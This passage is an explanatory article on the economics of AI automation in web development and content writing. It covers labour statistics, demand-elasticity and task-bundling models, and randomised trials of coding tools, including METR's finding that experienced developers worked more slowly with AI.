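# Economic effects of AI automation on web development and content production

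## What is routine digital work, and how are AI's effects on it measured?

Web development is the work of building websites, and content production is the work of making the text, images and video that go on them. Businesses buy this work from employees, agencies and freelancers, many of whom find clients through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr. Since 2022, generative AI (models that produce text, code, images or video from instructions) has done a growing share of it. Economists have tried to measure how this has affected the speed at which people work and the demand for their work.

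The share of workers who are self-employed differs between the trades, which affects what the statistics can measure. In the United States in 2025, self-employed workers held 18% of about 87,400 web developer jobs and 13% of 132,700 web and interface designer jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Web Developers and Digital Designers*. For writers, the share is 65% of 140,300 jobs, according to the Bureau's *Writers and Authors*, which counts copywriters together with novelists and screenwriters.

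### Two jobs and their tasks

Routine digital work is computer-based work with a familiar specification and a checkable result, such as a brochure website, a product description or a simple banner. Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025 for *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026). Three of them described a similar category, saying AI was replacing "basic" tasks such as banners, short essays and simple logos.

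Economists have long used "routine" in a narrower sense. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) defined a task as routine if machines could accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. Copywriting fell outside that definition, since very few computer technologies could then form a persuasive argument. Even now nobody can write down the rules for a good product description, but a shop owner can say what it should contain in a sentence and check the result in a minute, which is enough for a generative model to attempt the job.

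Paid jobs consist of many tasks, only some of which are routine. Virginia Career VIEW's *Web Developers* reproduces the task list for that job from O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. The tasks range from analysing users' needs and writing code to backing up files and renewing domain names. O\*NET OnLine's *Writers and Authors* lists twenty tasks, fewer than half of which consist of putting words together. The others include interviewing people to find out which features of a product to promote, and discussing changes with the client. Here are two typical jobs, stage by stage.

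| Stage | Five-page website for a plumber | Forty product descriptions for an online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing the brief | Not routine: the owner may not know yet which pages or customers matter | Not routine: someone has to choose the selling points and the tone |
| Drafting | Routine: layout and standard text follow a familiar pattern | Routine: the facts come from the supplier's data sheet |
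| Building | Routine: code, images, a contact form | Routine: formatting, titles, search terms, loading into the shop |
| Checking | Mostly routine: links, form, display on phones. Privacy and accessibility law needs judgement | Mostly routine: sizes and materials against the data sheet. Misleading claims need judgement |
| Delivering | Putting the site online is routine; handling the owner's second thoughts is not | Sending the file is routine; revising to taste is not |
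| Maintaining | Mostly routine: updates, backups, domain renewal. Rescuing a hacked site is not | Routine: new text when the product changes |

Routine tasks probably take up most of the hours in either job. The brief and the revisions take less time, but a client who uses AI for everything else still has to handle them, alone or with paid help.

### Three generations of coding tool

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, divide AI coding tools into three generations. The first was autocomplete. GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, suggests the next lines of code while the developer types. ChatGPT followed that November, and developers began copying code in and out of a chat window.

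Coding agents that work beside the developer appeared in early 2025. The developer describes a task, and the agent searches the project's files, edits several of them, runs the code and refines the result, while the developer watches and approves the changes. Agents that work alone followed within months. GitHub introduced one on May 19, 2025. A developer assigns it a task as they would assign one to a colleague, and the agent starts a virtual machine in the cloud, finds and edits the relevant code, runs tests and prepares a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews and then merges or rejects. The two kinds of agent overlap, because products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way, depending on the size of the task.

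Browser-based builders, such as Lovable, Bolt.new and Replit, matter more to the plumber. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes how they turn a description into a complete web application running at its own address. The user needs no programming knowledge, so these tools are well suited to self-service, where a client uses AI to do the work instead of hiring someone. Demirer and colleagues exclude Replit and Lovable from their data because the products are aimed mainly at non-developers. That is reasonable for a study of developers, but it leaves out self-service.

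Content tools have moved in the same direction. In 2022 the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney produced single pictures, and ChatGPT produced drafts that a writer could paste into a page. Later systems handle text, images and code together, so one request can produce a finished, illustrated page. Video generators can now produce clips as well.

As of late 2026, AI can do the routine stages of both jobs in the table. An agent can build, test and revise the five-page site, and a chatbot can write forty descriptions from a data sheet. The cost to a light user is small. Michels and colleagues report that in mid-2026, monthly subscriptions ranged from free to $100 for Copilot and from free to $200 for Cursor, an AI code editor. Heavy use can be far more expensive, and three developers who kept about a hundred Codex agents running incurred a bill of $1.3 million in thirty days. Studies from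 2022 and 2023 tested tools that completed lines of code or drafted paragraphs, so their results do not apply to agents.

### Productivity, labour demand, employment and pay

Suppose a freelancer charges $1,000 for a five-page site that takes ten hours, and AI cuts the time to six. Productivity, here the number of sites per hour, rises by 67%. Labour demand, the amount of human work that clients want to buy at a given price, may rise or fall, depending on how many more sites they order as prices fall. If they order the same number as before, they buy 40% fewer hours. Pay depends on how much the freelancer can still charge. At $500 a site, the hourly rate drops from $100 to $83. Employment may not change, because a freelancer who has lost half of their clients still counts as self-employed.

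A trial in which developers work faster is not evidence that they will earn more or that anyone will lose a job. Pay can also fall while employment stays steady.

Measured productivity depends on what counts as output. Software developers save their work in bundles of changes called commits, combine commits into pull requests, keep each project in a repository, and publish finished versions as releases. AI can multiply the lines of code while barely changing the number of releases. Michels and colleagues found that confusing output volume with productivity was one reason published results seem to contradict each other.

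### How researchers isolate the effect of AI

A randomised controlled trial decides by chance which people can use AI, or which tasks they can use it for. In a large enough sample, chance spreads skill and difficulty evenly between the groups, so researchers can attribute the difference in results to AI. The result holds for the people, tasks and tools in the trial. Michels and colleagues conjecture that AI produces real gains on new code, but that these shrink or reverse on mature codebases. If they are right, a trial on a ten-year-old project is a poor way to predict AI's effects on brochure websites, which are nearly always new. These trials cannot detect substitution in the market, because the researchers have already arranged for a person to do the work.

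Difference-in-differences estimates the effect of an event that nobody randomised, such as the launch of ChatGPT, by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected group over the same period. In an invented example, clients on a marketplace post 1,000 writing jobs and 1,000 video-editing jobs a month before the launch. A year later, they post 800 writing jobs and 950 video-editing jobs a month. Writing jobs have fallen by 200, but video-editing jobs have also fallen by 50, presumably for reasons unrelated to chatbots. The estimated effect of AI is therefore a loss of 150 writing jobs a month, or 15% of the starting level.

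Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* describes a study with this design, which measured freelancers in fields such as copyediting and proofreading against a comparison group in video editing and data entry. The estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would have followed parallel trends without AI. If AI also reduces demand for the comparison group, the estimate is too small. This problem has grown as AI tools have improved, and video editing, a sensible comparison in 2022, would be a bad one now.

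An event study follows the gap between two groups week by week around the date of a change. Demirer and colleagues line up each developer's record on the week in which he or she first used a tool, pair the developer with a similar one who never adopted it, and estimate

Yᵀᵢₜ − Yᶜᵢₜ = Σₖ βₖ · 1{t − t\*ᵢ = k} + αᵢ + εᵢₜ

The left side is the difference in output between adopter and match in week t, with each person's output divided by their own earlier average. The adoption week is t\*, and βₖ is the average gap k weeks from adoption, covering 11 weeks before to 30 weeks after. αᵢ accounts for lasting differences between the two people in a pair, and εᵢₜ is noise. If the βs stay near zero before adoption and jump afterwards, the tool is a plausible cause of the jump.

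Developers choose when to adopt AI tools and tend to do so when they are busy, so AI is not the only possible cause of higher output after adoption. Demirer and colleagues therefore required each matched developer to have made a pull request on the corresponding date. They took the matched developers' output from exactly one year earlier, because a developer who seems not to use AI in 2025 may be using it privately. They also ran the same analysis on two coding tools without AI and found very small effects.

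The average gain per developer can differ widely from the gain in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%, from 101 commits to 112. Demirer and colleagues report the effect on the average user, which is a poor guide to total output.

Estimates from any of these methods come with a confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. If an estimated fall of 15% has a 95% interval from 5% to 25%, the size of the fall is uncertain. If the interval runs from a fall of 35% to a rise of 5%, there may have been no fall. Strictly, 95% means that if researchers drew new samples many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true effect. The interval accounts only for chance, so an estimate with a narrow interval can still be wrong if the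 comparison group was badly chosen.

### Exposure scores

Most employment data do not record who uses AI, so researchers rank occupations by AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. They then check whether employment has changed more in the highest-scoring occupations. The best-known score, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, rates each task by whether a language model could help on its own or only with additional software, and combines the ratings for each occupation. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) points out that this score does not record workers completing tasks with AI. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* says the scores "are not measurements; they are conjecture".

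*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compares the Eloundou score with Anthropic's data on observed AI use across 756 occupational groups and reports a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. The score ranks occupations roughly in the right order, but small differences between scores mean little. Scores also depend heavily on the rater. Michelle Yin of Northwestern University and her co-authors asked four AI models to assess exposure from the same task descriptions. The share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14% to 51%, Yin writes in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026). When the team linked the scores to local employment, one model's ratings predicted job losses and another's predicted job gains.

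Even a perfect exposure score would not show that AI had replaced anyone. Court reporters rank near the top on some measures, yet *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), a report from OpenAI, notes that in most jurisdictions the law still requires a human to certify each transcript. Exposure scores also miss effects on price. One freelancer in Hasan's interviews had clients who offered less, saying they could do the work with AI too. Such a claim can lower an offer even if the clients never do the work themselves or are wrong that they could.

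### Where substitution would appear first

Most of the evidence comes from five kinds of data, which differ in how soon they would show AI doing work that a person would otherwise have been paid to do. The timings are approximate.

| Data | What they record | When substitution would appear | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | Speed and quality on set tasks | Never | The market for the work |
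| Code repositories | Commits, pull requests, releases | Never directly; changes in output appear at once | Private projects, and work that nobody commissioned |
| Freelance job posts | Short jobs that clients want done | Within weeks or months | Work arranged off the platform |
| Vacancies | Employers' plans to hire | Within months | Freelance work; advertised jobs that nobody fills |
| Payrolls | People on staff and their pay | After months or years | The self-employed |

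Freelance job posts respond fastest to AI because each one is a new decision to buy. A shop owner who tries ChatGPT in March and likes the result posts no job in April. Data on these posts also come out quickly. Upwork (2025) publishes a monthly hiring report, and the November 2025 report drew on more than a million job posts in its US marketplace. Employment contracts are slower to change, and Brookings notes that an employee's job bundles many tasks, of which AI may take over only a few. The employer is then more likely to leave the next vacancy unadvertised than to dismiss someone, so vacancies should fall before payrolls do.

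Payroll data exclude the self-employed, a serious gap in content work because it leaves out about two thirds of American writers. The survey behind the Bureau of Labor Statistics' wage figures excludes them too, so self-employed copywriters could lose much of their income without any change in the median wage for writers. A fall in freelance job posts, on the other hand, may overstate AI's effect on salaried staff, because short jobs with well-defined deliverables are the easiest to hand to AI.

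Researchers also can't tell from a missing job post what the client did instead. The plumber may have built the site with Lovable, asked an office assistant to do it with AI, bought a template, or given up on having a website. Only the first two are substitution by AI, and researchers need data on clients to distinguish them from the other two.

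## When does higher productivity reduce the demand for workers?

Designers and developers lose work to AI if lower prices do not bring in enough extra orders to make up for the hours saved on each site. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) provides the usual framework for this question. Machines take over tasks that people used to do (the displacement effect). They also make the product cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend their savings on other things, which creates work in the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect). Technology also brings new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines, at least for a while.

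In the plumber's case, AI displaces the freelancer who would have written the pages and the code. If the price falls, an electrician who could not justify spending $1,000 may order a site too, and someone has to agree the brief with her and handle any changes she wants. New tasks might include adding a chatbot to the site or reviewing AI-generated code. But the productivity effect does not always help the people who were displaced, because a plumber who saves $500 on a website may spend it on van repairs.

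New tasks may also come too slowly to offset displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment over the three decades before their study to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth.

### The basic calculation

Let *a* be output per hour, here the number of websites, and *w* the hourly wage. If competition pushes the price of a site down to the cost of the labour in it, the price is w/a. Let *e* be the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. The quantity bought is then proportional to the price to the power of −e. Dividing it by output per hour gives the hours of work that clients buy:

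hours = k · (w/a)⁻ᵉ ÷ a = k · w⁻ᵉ · aᵉ⁻¹

The constant k stands for the size of the market. With a fixed wage, hours are proportional to aᵉ⁻¹, so higher productivity increases hours if e is above 1 and reduces them if e is below 1. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) derives the same condition for a whole industry. The division by *a* is the displacement effect, and the growth in orders is the part of the productivity effect that stays in the trade. The formula does not include new tasks.

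In a hypothetical market, freelancers sell 100 sites a month at $1,000 each, and each site takes ten hours. If productivity doubles, a site takes five hours and costs $500.

| Elasticity | Sites sold | Hours of work | Change in hours | Change if 40% of clients also turn to self-service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 1,000 | | |
| 0.5 | 141 | 707 | −29% | −58% |
| 1 | 200 | 1,000 | 0% | −40% |
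| 1.5 | 283 | 1,414 | +41% | −15% |

Self-service can therefore turn a gain in hours of work into a loss. With an elasticity of 1.5, hours rise by 41% if every client still hires someone, but fall by 15% if clients who account for 40% of orders build their own sites. Losing 29% of orders is enough to cancel the gain.

Clients turn to self-service because their own costs have fallen, and a freelancer's price cut may not bring them back. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) compares the costs to organisations of buying software and building it. The cost of buying includes the price, integration, administration and being locked in to a supplier. The cost of building includes writing, checking, hosting and maintaining the software, switching to it, and the expected cost of failures. Better AI may make writing the software cheaper, but the paper leaves open whether it also lowers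 the costs of checking, maintenance and failures.

The plumber's choice works the same way. Suppose the plumber's time is worth $80 an hour. Hiring a freelancer costs $500 plus two hours of briefing and review, or $660 in total. Building the site alone takes ten hours and a $25 subscription, or $825, so the plumber hires the freelancer. If a better tool cuts the ten hours to five, building the site costs $425 and the freelancer loses the job. The 40% in the table is invented, and Malo and colleagues could not measure a real rate of substitution from their data.

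### Prices, wages and the cost of AI

The calculation assumes full pass-through, where clients get the whole saving. If freelancers instead charge $750 for the five-hour site, then with an elasticity of 1.5, clients order 154 sites rather than 283, and hours fall by 23% instead of rising by 41%. The freelancers still earn 15% more in total, because they now make $150 an hour. Agencies with long-standing clients have the best chance of keeping prices up. On a marketplace where dozens of people bid for each job, the price will probably end up closer to $500.

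The calculation also holds the hourly wage at $100. If demand is inelastic (e = 0.5) and freelancers are short of work, some will cut their rates. At $80 an hour, a site costs $400, and hours fall by 21% instead of 29%, but total income falls by 37% instead of 29%. Data on hours or employment alone would make the pay cut seem less harmful than holding the wage at $100.

Wages can also change because the work changes. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that automating the expert parts of a job lowers pay but lets less expert workers enter, while automating the simple parts raises pay but leaves fewer people qualified. If AI writes all the code, people who can't program can start selling websites, so the number of sellers may grow and the going rate may drop.

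The formula also omits the cost of AI, which can reverse the result. Suppose AI does six of the original ten hours of work and the elasticity is 1.5. If the AI is free, the price falls to $400, orders almost quadruple and total human hours rise by 58%. If the AI costs $570 for work that a person did for $600, the price falls only to $970, orders rise by 5% and human hours fall by 58%. AI displaces the same amount of work per site in both cases, but clients have little reason to order more when it is barely cheaper than a person. Most brochure websites are near the first case because a light user's subscription is cheap. Projects that keep many agents running may be closer to the second.

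### The rebound argument

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines would increase coal consumption because people would find so many new uses for cheap power. People now make the same argument about programmers. Substitution and the Jevons paradox come from one formula with different elasticities, although the programmer Kent Beck presents them in *programming deflation* as contradictory answers from economics. Some rebound occurs whenever the elasticity e is above zero, since clients buy more at the lower price, but the Jevons paradox requires e to be above 1.

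The elasticity of demand may change as prices fall. Bessen's 2019 chapter explains this by the different uses people have for a product. A first set of clothes is worth buying at a high price, while cloth for curtains is worth buying only at a low one. When cloth is expensive, people can't afford most of its uses, so a price cut leads to many new purchases. Once people have clothes and curtains, another cut leads to few. Output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but cloth consumption rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more workers. Later, demand grew more slowly than output per worker. The broadwoven textile industry employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though Bessen attributes some of the losses to trade.

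Bessen estimated that the elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 to 0.02 in textiles, from 3.49 to 0.16 in steel and from 6.77 to 0.15 in cars, according to Empirical Economics of AI, a website that summarises such research. If digital work follows the same course, early gains in employment will be weak evidence of what happens once most needs are met.

Higher productivity could start to reduce the demand for workers at different times in web development and copywriting. Many small businesses still have no site, or have one that they would replace if it cost less. But a plumber needs only one site, and after that any extra demand has to come from redesigns, more pages or new features. A shop with forty products needs forty descriptions. It might pay for versions in other languages or for different groups of customers, but it has no obvious use for ten times as many descriptions of the same products.

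Nobody appears to have published a direct estimate of the price elasticity of demand for websites, copy or custom software. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) applies Jevons's argument to software but treats the size of the demand response as an open empirical question.

The closest evidence comes from US software as a whole. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, finds that output per developer, adjusted for prices, grew by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, while total output grew by about 9.3% a year. Demand therefore grew faster than productivity, and Bessen concludes that it is elastic enough to keep creating developer jobs.

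These figures don't determine the elasticity, because demand can grow for reasons other than price. If prices fell as fast as productivity rose, and falling prices explained all the growth in output, the elasticity would be about 1.5. But if output would have grown by 4% a year anyway, for instance because companies were investing heavily in AI products, the same figures imply an elasticity of about 0.85. In that case, the rise in productivity would have slowed employment growth. The data also cover every kind of software, from banking systems to games, so they are a poor guide to the market for five-page websites.

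In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), who work for OpenAI and Upwork, compare their findings on freelancing to a rebound. They looked at Upwork job posts that asked for AI skills or tools, or for someone to improve AI output. On the hourly contracts that followed, freelancers worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days than on other contracts in the same field and month. Posted hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher. However, this compares different projects, and clients who want AI in a project may simply have larger projects. To show a rebound, the researchers would have to track demand for a given kind of work as its price fell.

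### The inflection-point model

Self-service probably spreads gradually as the tools improve. Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2026), in an article also called *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, model a market in which AI both lowers freelancers' costs and takes away some of their clients. They wanted to explain why web developers on one freelance marketplace gained work after ChatGPT launched, while translators lost it.

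The model is a version of Cournot competition, in which a fixed number of sellers offer the same service and each decides how much to supply, knowing that extra supply lowers the price for everyone. In a simplified form, the price is A minus the total number of jobs done, where A measures the size of the market. Each job costs a freelancer *c*, mostly in time. A freelancer who does *q* jobs earns a profit of (price − c) × q, and takes on jobs until one more would add nothing to that profit. With n identical freelancers, each of them does

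q = (A − c) / (n + 1)

AI reduces both A and c. The table uses invented numbers and four freelancers.

| | Market size (A) | Cost per job (c) | Jobs per freelancer | Price | Profit per freelancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 50 | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| Moderate AI | 95 | 35 | 12 | 47 | 144 |
| Strong AI | 70 | 30 | 8 | 38 | 64 |

Moderate AI cuts the cost of a job by 15 and the size of the market by only 5, so freelancers do more jobs and make more profit. Moving from moderate to strong AI cuts costs by another 5 but shrinks the market by another 25, which leaves freelancers worse off than without AI. The inflection point lies between these two levels, where the market starts to shrink faster than costs fall.

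In this model, the number of jobs can rise while total hours fall. If a job's only cost is the freelancer's time, total time falls from 500 (10 jobs at 50) to 420 with moderate AI and 240 with strong AI, so demand for labour falls even in the phase that looks like a boom. Revenue per freelancer also falls, from 600 to 564, while profit rises. Researchers who see only what clients paid could mistake the lower revenue for a loss to freelancers.

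The prediction that gains come first and losses later depends on an assumption about how clients leave. Qiao and colleagues assume that costs fall in proportion to the share of tasks that AI can do, while the market shrinks slowly at first and then faster. They argue that adoption speeds up as clients recommend AI to each other, share know-how and get specialised software. This is plausible, but many clients with simple jobs might instead leave as soon as a usable tool appears, while the rest want a person whatever AI can do. Losses could then come before gains. For example, if A falls straight to 80 while costs fall to 35, jobs per freelancer drop from 10 to 9. If A then falls only to 78 while costs fall to 25, jobs per freelancer rise to 10.6.

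The model also holds the number of freelancers constant. If moderate AI makes the work easy enough for five more people to join the original four, each freelancer does 6 jobs instead of 12. In a trade that anyone can enter, newcomers could absorb the whole gain before the market starts to shrink.

On this account, web development had not reached its inflection point in 2023, when AI could suggest code but could not finish a project. Coding agents and browser-based builders can now finish a simple site, so the marketplace results from that year cannot show whether web development has since passed that point.

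### Weak and strong bundles

The models so far leave out how the tasks in a job fit together. AI may be able to write the pages of the plumber's website, but a freelancer loses that work only if someone can separate the writing from the rest of the job and still get a good website.

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) divides jobs by how costly it is to separate their tasks. In a weak bundle, AI can do one task on its own while a person does the rest. The job becomes narrower, and workers lose out if demand for the product is inelastic enough. In a strong bundle, separating the tasks would cost too much, so AI helps the worker without taking over any of the job. Notes on a talk at Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance list three things that can hold a bundle together: the need to coordinate actions, knowledge from one task that helps with another, and results that clients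 can measure only for the job as a whole.

Writing forty product descriptions is a weak bundle of tasks because the tasks are easy to separate. A shop can check each description against the data sheet, and whoever chooses the selling points does not have to write the sentences. A brochure site with agreed content is nearly as easy to split up. The bundle is stronger when a plumber is paying for customer enquiries. If none come, the cause could be the text, the layout or a bad brief, so the plumber has good reason to hire one person who is responsible for all of it. That person can use AI for most of the work and still keep the job. Selling a result may therefore protect a freelancer better than selling pages, unless clients decide they can manage the whole job themselves.

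AI can also change which tasks belong to a job without taking over any of them. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026), a job's wage depends on its most expert task. Giving an expert simple tasks wastes expensive time, but anyone else who takes them on has to reconstruct what the expert did. Suppose a designer earns $100 an hour and an assistant $30, and loading the text and pictures into a site takes either of them three hours. If the assistant first needs eight hours to understand the project, the assistant's time would cost $330 and the designer's only $300, so the designer keeps the task. If AI produces a clear summary that cuts the eight hours to one, the assistant's cost falls to $120, and the task moves to the assistant even though AI does none of the loading.

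Actual automation can have the opposite effect. Gans finds that a job tends to split when standardised interfaces let anyone plug in the machine, and that it can widen when running the machine takes knowledge only the job-holder has. A designer who knows what a plumber wants on their website may get an agent to load the content in a few minutes, which would preserve the designer's job but eliminate the junior assistant's. Occupational averages that combine designers and assistants could miss this loss.

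### Chains of tasks

The order of the tasks also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, each of which a person or an AI can do. When AI does several steps in a row, forming a chain, the worker needs to check only the last result. The worker repeats the chain until every step succeeds. If one check takes time t and the AI succeeds at the steps with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the expected checking time is t ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × …).

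Their numerical example has three steps, to which a website can supply the labels.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to instruct AI and check one attempt | Chance that AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and code the pages | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Connect an old booking system | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Make the site work on phones | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the worker chooses the quicker method for each step separately, they do the first two by hand and give only the phone version to AI, for a total of 35.4 units of time. If AI does all three and the worker checks only the finished site, the expected time is 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6. AI therefore connects the booking system even though a person is better at it, because doing that step by hand would break the chain of AI steps and require another check. A freelancer who relies on being better than AI at one awkward step could lose that work too.

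The saving depends on a final check that catches every failure. A quick look at the site on a phone would show a broken menu, but perhaps not a booking that never arrives or a form that breaks privacy law. Demirer, Horton and colleagues note that longer checks would not remove the advantage, as long as the extra checking takes less time than doing the added step separately. But failures that the check misses could be expensive for a business website.

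With chains, it also matters whether the steps that suit AI are next to each other. In another of their examples, two steps suit AI fairly well and two suit it badly. If the steps alternate, AI is not worth using and the work takes 28 units of time. If the two suitable steps are side by side, AI does both and the total falls to 24.2. On a brochure site, drafting, building and most of the checking come one after another, so they suit a chain. But an agency has to stop after each stage if its client approves the text before the design and the design before the build. A plumber using a browser-based builder can wait to review the finished site, and so may benefit more from the same AI.

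To test the model, the team combined exposure scores and data on actual AI use with data on the order of steps in work. The order came from documented business processes and from a language model that sequenced the tasks in O\*NET. The steps done by AI tended to come in consecutive runs. AI did a smaller share of the work when the steps suited to it were scattered, even when the number of such steps was the same. Two occupations with equal exposure scores can therefore have quite different amounts of automation.

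In this model, better AI may have little effect until long chains become reliable enough to use, and then a large effect all at once. Trammell (2026), in *Workflows and Automation*, reaches a similar conclusion for another reason. People who do one task get better at related ones, so they may keep doing work that AI could do. For example, a web developer who never writes code may become worse at judging it. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks therefore adds little output, while automating the rest adds more.

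It is unclear whether web and content jobs will become broader or narrower. Chains could have either effect, according to Demirer, Horton and colleagues. They reduce the skill needed for the tasks that people keep, which makes it easier to combine many tasks in one job, but they also make it easier to pass work between people. In the Upwork data, Chin and colleagues found that posts involving AI covered slightly more distinct tasks, with an average of 3.35 against 3.19 in other posts.

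## How much faster do developers complete a task with AI?

In randomised trials, developers have taken anywhere from 56% less time to 19% more time per task with AI than without it. The early trials tested simple coding assistants, often on small programming tasks invented by the researchers. Later ones tested chatbots and agents on real work in existing projects.

### Trials of the first tools

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) tested GitHub Copilot with 95 developers recruited through Upwork. They asked each developer to write a basic web server (the software that answers a browser's request for a page) in JavaScript. Developers with Copilot took 56% less time than those without it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

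Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, say that this task is unrepresentative of most software development and that the model had probably seen a lot of similar code in training. These points make the trial a weaker guide to software in general but more relevant to brochure websites, which are also small, new and similar to thousands of others.

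Cui and colleagues ran field experiments on everyday work at three companies and published the results in *Management Science* in 2026. Developers with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, measured by pull requests. The experiments tested AI weaker than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. If developers worked the same hours and each pull request contained as much work as before, they spent about 21% less time on each one. But as Becker and colleagues point out, developers would also raise the count by splitting the same work into smaller pull requests.

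In a trial at Google, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (*How Much Does AI Impact Development Speed?*, 2024) timed 96 engineers on a set task. Those with AI took 21% less time. The researchers did not say which model the engineers used. Cui's figure is also 21%, but the match may be a coincidence, because Paradis's team timed a task and Cui's counted pull requests.

### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, timed experienced developers on their own work. They recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code.

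Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and broke up any that would take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported their hours, including time spent on changes reviewers asked for. Because they listed the tasks before the coin flip, they could not inflate the result by splitting one task into several.

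The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The estimate comes from the equation

log Tᵢ = α + β · AIᵢ + δ · log Fᵢ + εᵢ

Tᵢ is the time task i took, and AIᵢ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. Fᵢ is the developer's own forecast of the time without AI, α is a constant and εᵢ is noise. The equation in effect compares tasks that the developers expected to take equally long. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so a 19% increase corresponds to a β of about 0.17. The coin flips happened to allow AI on slightly harder tasks, so comparing average times without correcting for the forecasts would overstate the slowdown, at 34%.

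The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were less accurate, with average predicted cuts of 39% among 34 economists and 38% among 54 machine-learning specialists.

### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues labelled a sample of the screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it, and they also spent time writing prompts.

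The team examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. One was that the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and reading and testing the rest took time. 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to the code they did accept. The large size of the projects made this worse, since the AI sometimes edited unrelated parts of a file. The AI also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why an odd-looking line of code was needed for old data to work.

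Another explanation is that the developers, after five years on a project, often knew the solution already, so the AI could add little. The last is that they kept using the AI because they thought it was helping, although they were free to stop.

The evidence for each explanation is limited to interviews and small subsets of the 246 tasks, and Becker and colleagues describe it as speculative.

#### Experience with the tools

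Inexperience with Cursor probably doesn't explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, and they slowed down about as much as the others. Leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI also made little difference.

The trial can rule out a quick improvement over the first few dozen hours of using Cursor, but it provides almost no evidence about experts. Only one developer was initially known to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, and that developer worked about 25% faster with AI. After the paper came out, a second developer reported having used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. That developer had been slower with AI, and the average effect for the two was roughly zero.

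#### The small sample

Sixteen people is a small sample, and the low end of the interval is only 2%. The interval widens somewhat if the calculation allows for the chance that other developers would have responded differently. METR considered the slowdown less statistically robust than the finding that developers misjudge how much AI helps them.

#### More work per task

Developers may have done more on each task when they had AI. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that the ten developers who finished tasks both with and without AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code with it. If the extra lines made the software better, longer hours would not mean lower productivity. But AI can also write more code than a job needs. And the developers who said that AI had expanded their tasks slowed down less than the others, when they should have slowed down more if extra work explained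 the slowdown.

#### Errors in the data

The slowdown appeared in most checks on the data. It was 21% among developers who finished every task they had committed to. On tasks with usable recordings, it was 25% when time was measured from the recording and 24% when developers reported it themselves. Some tasks had not been through review by the end of the trial, but even under extreme assumptions about how long the review changes would have taken, the estimated slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

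After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Some had told the researchers that working with AI took less effort, and they may have accepted a slower pace for that reason.

### The follow-up and its missing developers

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. These agents changed both the developers' work and the experiment. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the new data were an unreliable signal of AI's effect.

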